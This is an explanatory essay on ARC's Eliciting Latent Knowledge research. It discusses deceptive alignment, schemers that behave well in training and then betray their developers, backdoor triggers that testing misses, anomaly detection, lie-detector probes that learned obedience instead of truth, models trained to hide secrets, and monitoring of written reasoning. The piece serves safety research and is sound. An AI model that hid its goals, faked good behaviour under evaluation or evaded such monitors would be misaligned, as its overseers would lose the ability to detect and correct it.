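One commenter on the post doubted that these stories lead to disaster. The commenter argued that even with a solution to ELK, an AI can give false or uninformative answers about things it doesn't know, but it can't use those things to carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system that has seemed cooperative turns against its operators. The commenter also asked how the child AI came to be built, and why the AI that built it hadn't used the same safety techniques on the child.

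This reply is strong if the vault contains a single system. To steal the diamond deliberately, that system would have to keep track of it, so an honest reporter could reveal where it was. The owner could also require the system to equip any child system it built with a reporter, which would give the owner a better-informed source to ask.

Shimi replied that the examples came from treating the planner and the predictor as separate, as in ARC's vault example. The planner might then prepare the treacherous turn without the predictor knowing. The predictor could in principle learn this, but it would do so only if its forecasts depended on that information.

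The commenter agreed that a separate planner would be a serious problem, at least in the worst case. A planner that reasons about its own actions has information about how and why it chose them, while the predictor receives only the sequence of actions. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easier to commit than to detect. A student can copy an essay from one book, but a teacher who has only the essay might have to search a library of ten million books to find the source.

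The commenter guessed at how ARC would deal with this in theory, warning that the guess was probably somewhat wrong. The predictor and reporter together would have to be able to search through all the computations the planner might have carried out. The number of these grows exponentially, so if the planner makes 100 choices with two options each, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, too many to check one at a time. In practice, developers would give the overseers "hints" about what the planner actually did.

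The commenter preferred to provide hints by having the planner and reporter share most of their computation. In this arrangement, one large network infers what is going on, and three small heads use the results. One head predicts observations, another chooses actions and learns from human feedback, and the third answers questions and learns by whatever method solves ELK. Nearly all the relevant knowledge should then be in the shared part, where the reporter can read it. To be safer, developers could also feed the planner head's internal activations, weights or outputs into the reporter.

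Another commenter questioned whether this could work, since the shared computation in ARC's design takes a complete sequence of actions as input, which the planner would still have to choose. The reply was that the network could take a list of actions of any length. The planner would start with an empty list, propose an action, add it to the list and use the longer list to choose the next one.

This arrangement would be like letting the teacher see which book the student opened, though she would still have to understand the evidence. The reporter would have to translate the planner's reasons as well as the predictor's picture of the world, and some of those reasons might have no equivalent in human terms. Small heads help because they leave little room for hidden computation, but they would have to be too small to hide anything important, and nobody in the discussion tried to define how small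 that is.

Shimi thought the post was "basically a hardness result" for ELK when developers don't have access to the planner, and said that ARC's report doesn't state that they need it. This access could depend on how early a laboratory involves its alignment team and on what architectures it can use. Without access, developers have to rely on the sequence of ever more general questions.

### When nobody knows where the diamond is

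Access to the planner doesn't help if the planner contains no knowledge to elicit. ARC's simplest planner, for example, is a brute-force search, with no hidden reasons behind its choice.

Such a search could still exploit a fact that no part of the system knows. In the earlier example, locking the doors scored 0.90 and a perfect fake scored 0.99. A plan that builds a child AI would also score 0.99 if the predictor were almost certain that the sensors would keep showing the diamond. A lazy predictor has stopped tracking the real diamond, so an honest reporter would say "yes" and leave the score unchanged. The search would then choose the child AI over the locks, although neither the planner nor the predictor knew what would happen to the diamond.

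The child might leave the diamond alone. But the search picked that plan because the child could be relied on to make things look fine, which is a worrying quality to select for in something nobody can predict. So the claim that an AI can't exploit what it doesn't know holds for deliberate deception but not for search. In the same discussion, the second commenter asked whether the problem was a form of the optimiser's curse that affected the predictor's own understanding, even if a reporter translated that understanding perfectly. That seems right for a planner of this kind.

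One solution would be to let the reporter give a third answer, that the predictor no longer tracks the diamond. The owner could treat this as a "no" and reject the plan. She would lose some good plans, perhaps including many of the cleverest ones, but the search could no longer gain anything from gaps in the predictor's tracking. A lazy predictor makes this difficult because it uses the same internal variable for the real diamond and for the picture. The reporter would have to detect that the variable's meaning had changed. The guarantee ARC asks for doesn't cover this, and it may be a hard translation problem itself.

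### The guarantee that oversight needs

The owner needs a stronger guarantee than ARC asks for if she is to rely on the reporter's answers when approving plans. If the planner chooses a plan using a fact that would lead her to reject that plan, the reporter must have access to the fact and reveal it in answer to a question she will actually ask. If the planner is a blind search, the reporter must also indicate when the predictor has stopped tracking what she is asking about. Otherwise, a "yes" could mean either that the diamond is safe or that nothing in the system is tracking it any more.

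A single network with a shared understanding of the world might meet the first condition without much extra work. A cautious owner could make up for some failures of the second by refusing any plan that builds another AI or touches the sensors. For an owner who only wants to veto dangerous plans, the stronger guarantee therefore adds substantially to ELK but is not obviously unreasonable.

Solving ELK wouldn't stop the paperclip advertisement. Even if the planner shared everything it knew about the viewer and the predictor predicted her perfectly for five years, she would still have no question she could ask to tell a bad influence from a good one. If ARC wants to use her later conclusions as the goal for a powerful AI, it also needs the averaging rule to work. That requires a way to obtain counterfactuals about other agents and a way to tell when the unusual conclusion is the sane one.

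## What a solution would do about deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues concede that the last step of their plan for outer alignment could train a deceptively aligned AI, even if every part of the plan works. The new cake-baking AI might want paperclips, realise that it is in training, and bake the cakes its trainers like until nobody can stop it.

ARC gives two reasons why work on ELK should help with this anyway, but it spends only a few lines on them, so they are closer to research leads than to a worked-out plan.

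### Two agents with the same loss

One reason a solution to ELK might help with deceptive alignment is that the two problems have the same form. An AI that bakes well because it wants what the reward describes gets the same loss as one that does so to survive training, just as the direct translator gets the same loss as the human simulator. In both cases, developers need a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that favours one solution over another when both do the task equally well. ARC thinks the techniques that pick out the honest reporter would probably be "directly applicable" to picking out the honest agent.

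How well ELK methods carry over to deceptive alignment depends on the regularizer. One that ARC studied penalises computation. The direct translator can use what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to draw its own conclusion from the footage, so the penalty somewhat favours the translator. It should also favour an honest agent over a deceptive one, which has to bake the cake and also work out whether it is in training. But the advantage may be tiny. If baking takes a million steps of computation and checking for signs of training takes a hundred, the honest agent uses only 0.01% less computation, and the deceptive agent could make up the difference with a goal that is simpler to represent.

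ARC found that penalising computation doesn't solve ELK on its own either. If the predictor is complicated enough, translating its knowledge may take more computation than imitating a human, in which case the penalty favours the reporter that imitates a human.

Another of ARC's ideas relies on the reporter being much simpler than the predictor. This seems harder to apply to an agent, because a reporter is a small addition to a network that already contains the knowledge, while an agent's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned.

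A solution to ELK could also help more directly. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* suggests checking whether a model's beliefs are consistent with its actions being helpful. Developers who kept a reporter running after deployment could ask it about each cake before anyone ate it. An agent that had deliberately poisoned a cake would know about the poison, and an honest reporter would reveal it, even if the agent had behaved well in training.

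Using ELK against deceptive alignment needs a worst-case solution, since the network that the reporter reads may be working against its developers. The developers would also have to ask the right questions about every important action for as long as they used the system.

### Keeping the knowledge without the agent

ARC's other reason is that developers might use imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge that people could use themselves, to learn what an agent knows "instead of learning the agent itself". If people used everything Cakey would have learned to decide which cakes to bake, Cakey would not exist and so could not stage a coup.

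The cake plan does this in its first step but trains a new agent in its last. To keep the protection, developers would have to avoid training that agent too, and have people act on the knowledge it would have had. People consulting an enormous body of knowledge would probably be much slower than an agent acting alone. Developers could train a fast model to imitate them, but a deceptive model could imitate them well until it had a reason to stop.

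Solving ELK would make a model's latent knowledge easier to use, but developers would still need a way to get a fast final system without another round of training that could go wrong.

### The runner that missed the coin

Sam Marks's plan to extract human values from a predictor has the same gap. He argued that the resulting utility function should keep working in unfamiliar situations because it would come from a world model that kept working. A commenter accepted this but pointed out that the policy, the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions, could still pursue a different goal.

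The commenter's example was CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels. Researchers gave the agent 10 points for reaching a coin and no other reward, which matched what they wanted it to do. But in the training levels, the coin was always at the end, so an agent that ran to the end scored as well as one that looked for the coin. The agent learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the researchers put the coin somewhere else.

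The reward was correct. It would have given the agent zero for every coin it missed, and further training on the new levels could have fixed the mistake. Marks suggested that the lesson might be never to stop training a policy, but noted that an agent that keeps learning also keeps exploring, which can be unsafe.

The commenter agreed that continued training would help a lot, but not necessarily against a policy that reasons "I'll behave well until the moment I strike". If the reward depends only on whether each output was good, this policy receives full reward until it strikes, and by then it may have taken over.

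The CoinRun agent is also much easier to catch than a deceptive one because it doesn't hide what it has learned. Moving the coin once reveals the problem, but a deceptive agent that recognised the test would fetch the coin. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them, and that a system that simply wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned. If a capable system drifted towards such a goal, training would reinforce the change.

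### Mistakes that people can afford

Whether continued training is enough depends on how much damage a system can do before the training takes effect. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argues that the main difficulty in such situations is finding a good objective.

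The argument compares the AI with an aligned system that is equally capable. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. At each step the AI gives the output y_t, while an aligned system would have given y*_t. The total cost of using the AI instead of the aligned system is then

U_0(y*_0) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

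The intermediate terms in the sum cancel because U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t). Both describe a future in which the AI has made its own choices up to step t and an aligned system makes the rest. The total loss in utility is therefore the sum of the losses from individual mistakes. A correct reward measures each mistake, and retraining makes mistakes rarer.

For well-behaved training problems, standard results limit this total to roughly ρk√T, ignoring a constant factor. Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the AI makes before it is retrained, and T is the total number of decisions. Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions for the proof, but Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them.

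Suppose a bad decision loses at most 1 unit and retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up. Over a million decisions, the total loss is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million, it is at most a million units, or 0.01 per decision, so early mistakes matter less as the system continues to learn.

The limit is useless if a single decision can make people lose everything, because ρ is then as large as the total value at stake. A decision that leads to a successful coup is one example, and the coup also prevents any retraining. The low-stakes setting rules out such coups by assuming that no AI system can quickly seize resources or corrupt the training process.

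Even in this setting, people would have reason to want ELK. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still cause enormous harm if people couldn't understand the steps, because each step would get the wrong reward. He thinks a good objective probably requires something like "knowing what the model knows".

He expects this to help with catastrophes too, especially treacherous ones, since the model in some sense knows about the problem. When the stakes are low, honest answers can improve the reward after each action, and training can then correct the system's behavior. To prevent a catastrophe, they would have to reveal the problem before the system takes an irreversible action.

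### Looking for both problems at once

Mechanistic anomaly detection might catch a deceptively aligned AI. In ELK's example of an AI guarding a diamond, this method checks whether the diamond looks safe for the usual reason. A deceptive AI's outputs may similarly look good for a different reason than they did in training.

ARC gives the example of a network that predicts videos but has the goal of filling the world with more paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion.

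Both behaviours use the network's model of the world, but ARC hopes that an explanation of one won't fit the other. In training, the predictions change from video to video because the network expects different events, while its decision to predict honestly stays the same. During the rebellion, the predictions also depend on what it is useful for people to believe. A detector with an explanation of the training behaviour could flag that this explanation no longer accounts for the predictions.

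This anomaly detector looks for unusual processing, whereas an ordinary one looks for unusual inputs. The difference matters because a deceptive system may behave well until it receives a certain kind of request, and that request may look normal to people.

ARC thinks the same method could catch stranger failures. An honest predictor might suspect that it is running in a simulation, created by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. It could make sensible forecasts most of the time, then at a crucial moment predict whatever it thinks the simulation's creator would show it. Even though it wasn't planning to deceive anyone, relying on its forecasts would be as dangerous as relying on those of a deceptive predictor.

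Deception should be easier to handle than faked sensors in one respect, because developers could accept more false alarms, as long as people can examine the flagged cases. If they find a real betrayal, they can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. The vault's owner, by contrast, loses good defences if the detector flags everything unfamiliar.

ARC names two situations in which anomaly detection wouldn't be enough. In the first, even a temporary shutdown might cause a catastrophe, for example if people depended on something the system was running. In the second, people might have no way to judge the flagged case, so they wouldn't know what to train the system to do instead. An honest reporter would help with the second problem, so anomaly detection doesn't make ELK unnecessary even when it flags the right case.

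In *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* (2024), the EleutherAI interpretability team found that none of its new detectors consistently beat simpler ones that use only a network's activations. Detection also worked better on whole batches of cases than on single cases. This may be fine where mistakes do little harm, but a betrayal may involve only one action. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* similarly concludes that such techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them for higher-stakes ones.

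### Is betrayal unusual for a schemer?

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he questions whether a deceptive system's betrayal would look unusual.

He points out that such a system, often called a schemer, always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run. It gives good answers in training for that reason, and later betrays its developers for the same reason. If developers define "the usual reason" broadly enough to include this, the detector will miss the betrayal, but if they define it narrowly, the detector will keep flagging harmless things it hasn't seen before.

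ARC's rule for the diamond works only if bad reasons are rare in training. But a schemer's goal of gaining power would be the reason for every good answer it gave during training, so no threshold would exclude that reason.

ARC can reply that its explanations would describe computation, not motives. The schemer may want power on both occasions, but how it gets from its beliefs to its outputs changes when it stops answering honestly, and a fine-grained explanation might capture that change. Matolcsi accepts that there may be a way to distinguish the two cases, but says he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one. A schemer may also have committed small acts of sabotage throughout training, which would make a larger one stand out less.

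Matolcsi and his colleagues also had different expectations about false alarms. He suspected the detector would go off whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others expected it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure this counted as a disagreement, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

ARC often considers an easier version of the problem, in which developers already have a slow model that they trust. They train a faster model to give the same answers, and want to know when its answers differ without running the slow one. Having the slow model makes it clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes anomalies easier to find. His example is a program that plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, and a neural network that usually picks the same moves. He can't imagine matching parts of the network to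 parts of the search, so it is hard to see how the search would help anyone spot a deliberately bad move by the network.

ARC also suggests distinguishing new defences from faked sensors by predicting what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions. Half of an attack on the cameras might leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, whereas half of an honest defence might fail but the cameras would still agree about where the diamond was. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems. For example, if a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, leaving out half of the defence would also make the cameras disagree, so an honest AI would appear to have tampered with them.

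Treating faked sensors and deception as one problem has a limit. As Matolcsi notes, a system that knows people are no longer watching closely doesn't need to fake the cameras before it steals the diamond. If it leaves the cameras alone, a test for inconsistencies between them won't detect the theft.

### The present role of ELK in ARC's plan

ARC now focuses on explaining why neural networks behave as they do, and its plan starts with catastrophic behaviour in general. *Returning to ARC* describes explaining how a network behaves in training, using those explanations to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and building the predictions into a better loss function. Developers could then train a system until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably low.

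Ordinary testing can't provide such an estimate. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even a trigger that could turn up in testing might be extremely rare. If one input in a billion sets off the behaviour, a test on a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of missing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) therefore sets the goal of understanding networks' outputs better than random sampling allows.

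Developers could search for the trigger instead, but it might depend on something like a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can practically reverse. An explanation might still reveal the danger without anyone finding an input that sets it off. If it showed that the network would betray its developers whenever a 40-bit hash matched a stored value, they could treat the hash as random and estimate the chance of betrayal at about one in a trillion per input.

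ARC is a long way from doing this for a real system. In small language models, its methods beat simple sampling but not methods that search for the triggering inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports more accurate estimates than sampling, but only for untrained networks of a basic type. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

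Matolcsi raised a problem that would matter even if ARC could explain trained networks. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an explanation of a network has to include them as assumptions. But if the explanation could also include the assumption that the model always behaves nicely, developers couldn't use it to check whether the model does.

In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano replied that ARC now wants to explain everything about a network's computation and take only facts about its data as given, preferring the simplest ones. A good explanation could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact, but it shouldn't need to assume that the model always behaves nicely, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. He thinks the distinction can be made to work, but ARC hasn't tested it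 yet.

Under this plan, the Alignment Research Center can start estimating the risk of catastrophe without first solving ELK, though it still describes explanations as the most promising approach to the agenda in its ELK report. The staff member at the center who lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but says nobody has managed to state that hope as a precise mathematical conjecture.

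The original problem recurs when developers decide what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano explains in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC's estimator would never report that a model was trying to take over. Developers would instead ask how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when the model begins a takeover attempt, even if nobody investigates.

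This would catch a betrayal that an investigation could uncover, but it would miss a takeover hidden so well that investigators found nothing, as with the perfect fake in the vault. Christiano suggests asking about a more thorough investigation, in which people first shut down every AI at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to questions like this would provide most of what people want from alignment, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He says researchers will at some point have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations.

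He also expects explanations to help with that, but ARC hasn't worked on it much lately because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. The staff member is less comfortable with the delay and thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is what to align a system to, including how to tell a good world from one that people merely think is good.

If ARC's work on explanations succeeded first, developers might remove many forms of deceptive alignment without a solution to ELK. That makes ELK less of a prerequisite than the 2021 report suggested. But the remaining betrayals would be those that no investigation could reveal, and a very capable deceptive model would have a strong reason to choose one of them.

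## Whether safe AI is possible without solving ELK

ARC argues that people cannot leave ELK unsolved. Its argument starts from the intuition that people would be in a very bad position if AI systems made huge numbers of important decisions and nobody could get them to report basic facts they knew about the consequences.

Christiano and colleagues think that researchers who expect alignment to go well anyway are implicitly hoping either that ELK will be easy in practice or that people can get by with weaker systems until those systems have helped to solve alignment. ELK could be easy in practice even if honesty doesn't carry over from easy questions to hard ones, since another method, such as interpretability, might work.

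ARC had not spoken to anyone who expected ELK to be a real problem but thought it could safely be left unsolved forever. It gives the example of AIs building a factory in Tanzania that is so complicated that people can't tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone. Without a solution to ELK, people would have to either trust the factory anyway or stay in a permanent arms race with their own AI.

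This is a good argument that people must either solve ELK or avoid needing to, but it doesn't show that they need a worst-case solution. If ELK is easy in practice, a method that would fail on some conceivable network is good enough as long as nobody builds that network. If weaker systems are enough for now, people can put off solving ELK. They could also decide not to build the factory. ARC fears that somebody would build such systems anyway, but laws can change the incentives to build them.

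ARC also doesn't say that a worst-case solution is necessary. It says that with one, people would "no longer have to rely on hope", and would be much likelier to survive if AI progress is fast or the response to it is uncoordinated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that ELK is easy, and a 40% chance that weaker systems suffice if it isn't. That leaves a 30% chance that ELK is hard and weaker systems don't suffice. If a worst-case solution exists half the time, as Christiano guessed, finding it could help in at most half of those cases, or 15% of the total. Such a solution would be very valuable insurance, but most of the good outcomes in this example don't depend on it.

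### The right answer behind Bob's wrong one

In December 2023, Mallen and colleagues first posted an early test of whether ELK is easy in practice, using "quirky" language models. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and, when the name was "Bob", to make a particular mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high or taking the largest city in a region to be its capital.

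The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. In the hardest test, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles ELK, in which people can label only the easy cases and can't trust the system's answers to the hard ones.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

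(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On Bob's hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

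This was encouraging, but the result depended on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. Both kinds did well on the training questions. Mallen and colleagues proposed choosing the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well in training as the best one. This rule worked for these models, but it is not guaranteed to work for a vault's predictor.

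The study also points out that a method no more accurate than people can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. If cameras miss one fake in ten and a probe independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. But a planner that searches for high-scoring plans would look for the fakes that get past both, so combining the two methods helps more when the owner searches lightly.

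### Secrets that models learned to keep

Bob's errors don't involve any attempt to hide information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave advice that suited a female user but said it didn't know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and a third followed encoded instructions that it wouldn't reveal. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret with the help of various techniques.

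The most successful techniques had the secret-keeping model continue a partly written conversation. They worked more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the encoded instructions, but much less well on the secret word. Techniques that read the model's internals also helped, but less. The researchers think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, in which case its activations at that moment may contain nothing about the secret.

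That difficulty should matter less in the vault, where the predictor has to use its knowledge of a theft to forecast the footage (unless it has stopped tracking the diamond). The auditor's task was easy, though, because it knew what kind of secret to look for and, for the user's gender, had only two answers to choose from. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conversation might also have uncovered the secrets.

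### Facts that people judge badly

The closest experiment to ELK's central difficulty used a task that people do poorly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time. A language model trained only on labels it had produced itself was right 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on the correct labels.

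Their method searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea the model already has. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling each of two posts as more likely than the other to have been written by a man. The weight α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

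This is evidence that a model's knowledge can be elicited even when it exceeds that of its supervisors. But the annotators' answers never contradicted one another either, even though 40% of them were wrong. In the vault example, a reporter that imitated people would also give consistent and predictable answers. The search finds the true answers only if they fit together better than any other set of answers. The method did no better than guessing when it was used to elicit a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no reason to associate with good poetry.

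In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This irrelevant detail made performance worse. In another test, public statements could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning, and most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

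Another test used training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, as they would be for an owner whose plans were nearly all honest. A further test mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

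A method that follows a character's opinion rather than the solution makes much the same mistake as the human simulator. These tests used fairly small models, and a more capable one might represent truth more clearly. But people can easily check the maths problems used, so the methods failed on cases much easier to check than those ELK is about.

### What lie detectors pick up

Lie detection is a narrower task than ELK, because a detector only has to identify when a model contradicts its beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the one the same model consistently gave as an ordinary assistant. They then tested eight existing probes.

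Most of the probes scored well when each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on one of the models. But in that test the prompt alone showed whether the answer was true, since only the characters said false things. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it rated the false answer as more truthful about two times in three.

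To find out why, the researchers asked models to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but ignores the bracket instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored far below chance on this test, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. The probes that scored below chance had therefore learned to detect obedience at least as much as truth. In the probes' training data, honest answers had usually been obedient too.

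This is the problem of the two reporters on a small scale. The training data didn't distinguish truth from obedience, and the probes learned to detect obedience. The researchers fixed this by adding examples in which the model was told to give a wrong answer, and their new probe scored 0.976 on the characters. But the fix required them to know that obedience was the problem and to have examples where the true answer was the disobedient one. They could write such examples because they already knew the right answers, such as where a city is or which symbol a chemical element has, but nobody could write them for a theft that no human can detect. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect more confusions of this kind. On another model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such confusions but only 0.171 on the characters.

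Lies are harder to detect when a model has been trained to lie than when it has been told to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two cases in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, including one that believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

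| Detector | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the message itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing a model. They consider a stronger hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach. Their results fit earlier findings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), standard detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, especially if the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

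### Tests need an answer key

None of these experiments tests facts that humans couldn't check. Mallen and colleagues explain that in an area where human experts struggle, experimenters would have no correct answers to measure progress against. Experimenters therefore use questions they can answer, and withhold the answers from the method. The blog-post experiment came closest to testing facts humans couldn't check, because the annotators were bad at judging the posts, but the experimenters knew who had written each one.

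Lie detectors are also hard to test, because researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and showing this is itself a way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that the tests can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of these held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the sentence.

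Researchers could get a little closer by using facts that nobody can check yet. For example, they might ask a weather-forecasting model whether it will rain next week, then wait to see. This would test whether a method works before the answer is known, but not whether it works when people would never find out the answer, as with a perfect fake in the vault.

Some results suggest that elicitation improves as models become more capable. Mallen and colleagues recovered more of the gap from more capable models. The method that worked on the blog posts came closer to training on correct labels when the model was larger. All four detectors in the AI Security Institute's study did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. If this trend continues, ELK could turn out to be easy for the systems people actually build, which the theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out. But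 most failures have appeared when researchers separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In ELK, truth usually accompanies what people would believe, and separating the two requires cases where people are wrong and somebody knows it.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Other optimists would rather avoid the problem for as long as possible. The vault's owner could approve each step for a reason she understands, instead of rating predicted footage. For example, her AI might suggest locking the inner door because somebody is in the corridor. Faking the footage would give a plan no advantage, because no score would depend on it.

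Her understanding would then limit how well her vault could be defended. Debate could help her follow more, and so could recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge the next, more capable system. These methods may eventually fail to keep up with more capable systems, since some of what a network learns may take too much work to explain, but this hope only requires them to keep up until weaker systems have done enough useful work. Whether they would do so depends as much on politics and competition as on the methods. The hope is weakest if AI progress is fast and developers are racing, which is when ARC thinks a worst-case solution would help most.

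The ELK problem can also recur within a single step of a plan. Suppose the owner approves the step "install the lock that the design program recommends". She understands the instruction, but if developers trained the program on whether its locks appeared to hold, she doesn't know what the lock really does. Christiano and colleagues think one of the main benefits of studying ELK, even without solving it, is learning when it is unsafe to train a system on outcomes for part of a larger task. They also think that doing some alignment research in advance would better prepare people to delegate the rest to AI systems, which may be good at some parts of it and bad at others.

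### Reading what the system writes

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer. If the vault's planner wrote "play the old footage, then open the door", the owner could read this and reject the plan. She wouldn't need a reporter, because the important fact would already be in words.

In the AI Security Institute's study, a separate language model read the answers and written reasoning of each model trained to lie. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favoured a judge that could read it. They also hadn't told the models to keep their lies out of the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that monitoring may become harder if more capable models can control what they write.

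Even taken at face value, 0.82 would not be enough to protect the vault. Suppose a judge caught 82% of fakes and cleared 82% of honest plans. Given a million plans, 100 of them fake, it would flag 82 fakes and about 180,000 honest plans, and miss the other 18 fakes. A planner that picks the highest-rated plan would then pick one of those 18. The judge would be much more useful for deciding which of a few hundred conversations to investigate first.

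Written reasoning can also reveal only what the system writes down, and a network that directly predicts footage or the shape of a protein may write nothing. The hope is that a system couldn't work out a plan complicated enough to be dangerous without writing some of it down. That may well be true of some systems and not of others, so a developer who relied on it would need to keep checking whether it was true of their system.

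### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Another way to avoid the problem is to build a predictor that has no incentive to be dishonest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called Scientist AI. Its predictor is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed dataset.

An ordinary language model learns from text in which people make claims, so it can learn to imitate what people say. In Scientist AI, a first stage would turn most of the training text into records of who claimed what. In the vault example, "the guard reported on Tuesday that the diamond was safe" would enter the data as an event. "The diamond was safe on Tuesday" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability. The guard's report would count as evidence for it,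 but the predictor would also consider the footage and the guard's gambling debts.

This addresses the problem of mistaken labels, which favour a reporter that imitates people. If a label is only a record of what somebody said, the predictor can explain a wrong label as that person's mistake. An owner could then ask about the diamond itself rather than what somebody would say about it.

The predictor's training also ignores what its answers lead to. Nobody rewards it for pleasing a user or for bringing about some future event. It tries to match

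Pₙ(y | x),

the probability of statement y in context x according to Bayes' rule, given a starting set of assumptions and n pieces of data. If developers want a system that acts, they add a separate program that people can inspect, and have the predictor estimate the risk of each action first. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 1% when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, and a limit of 1 would block the answer.

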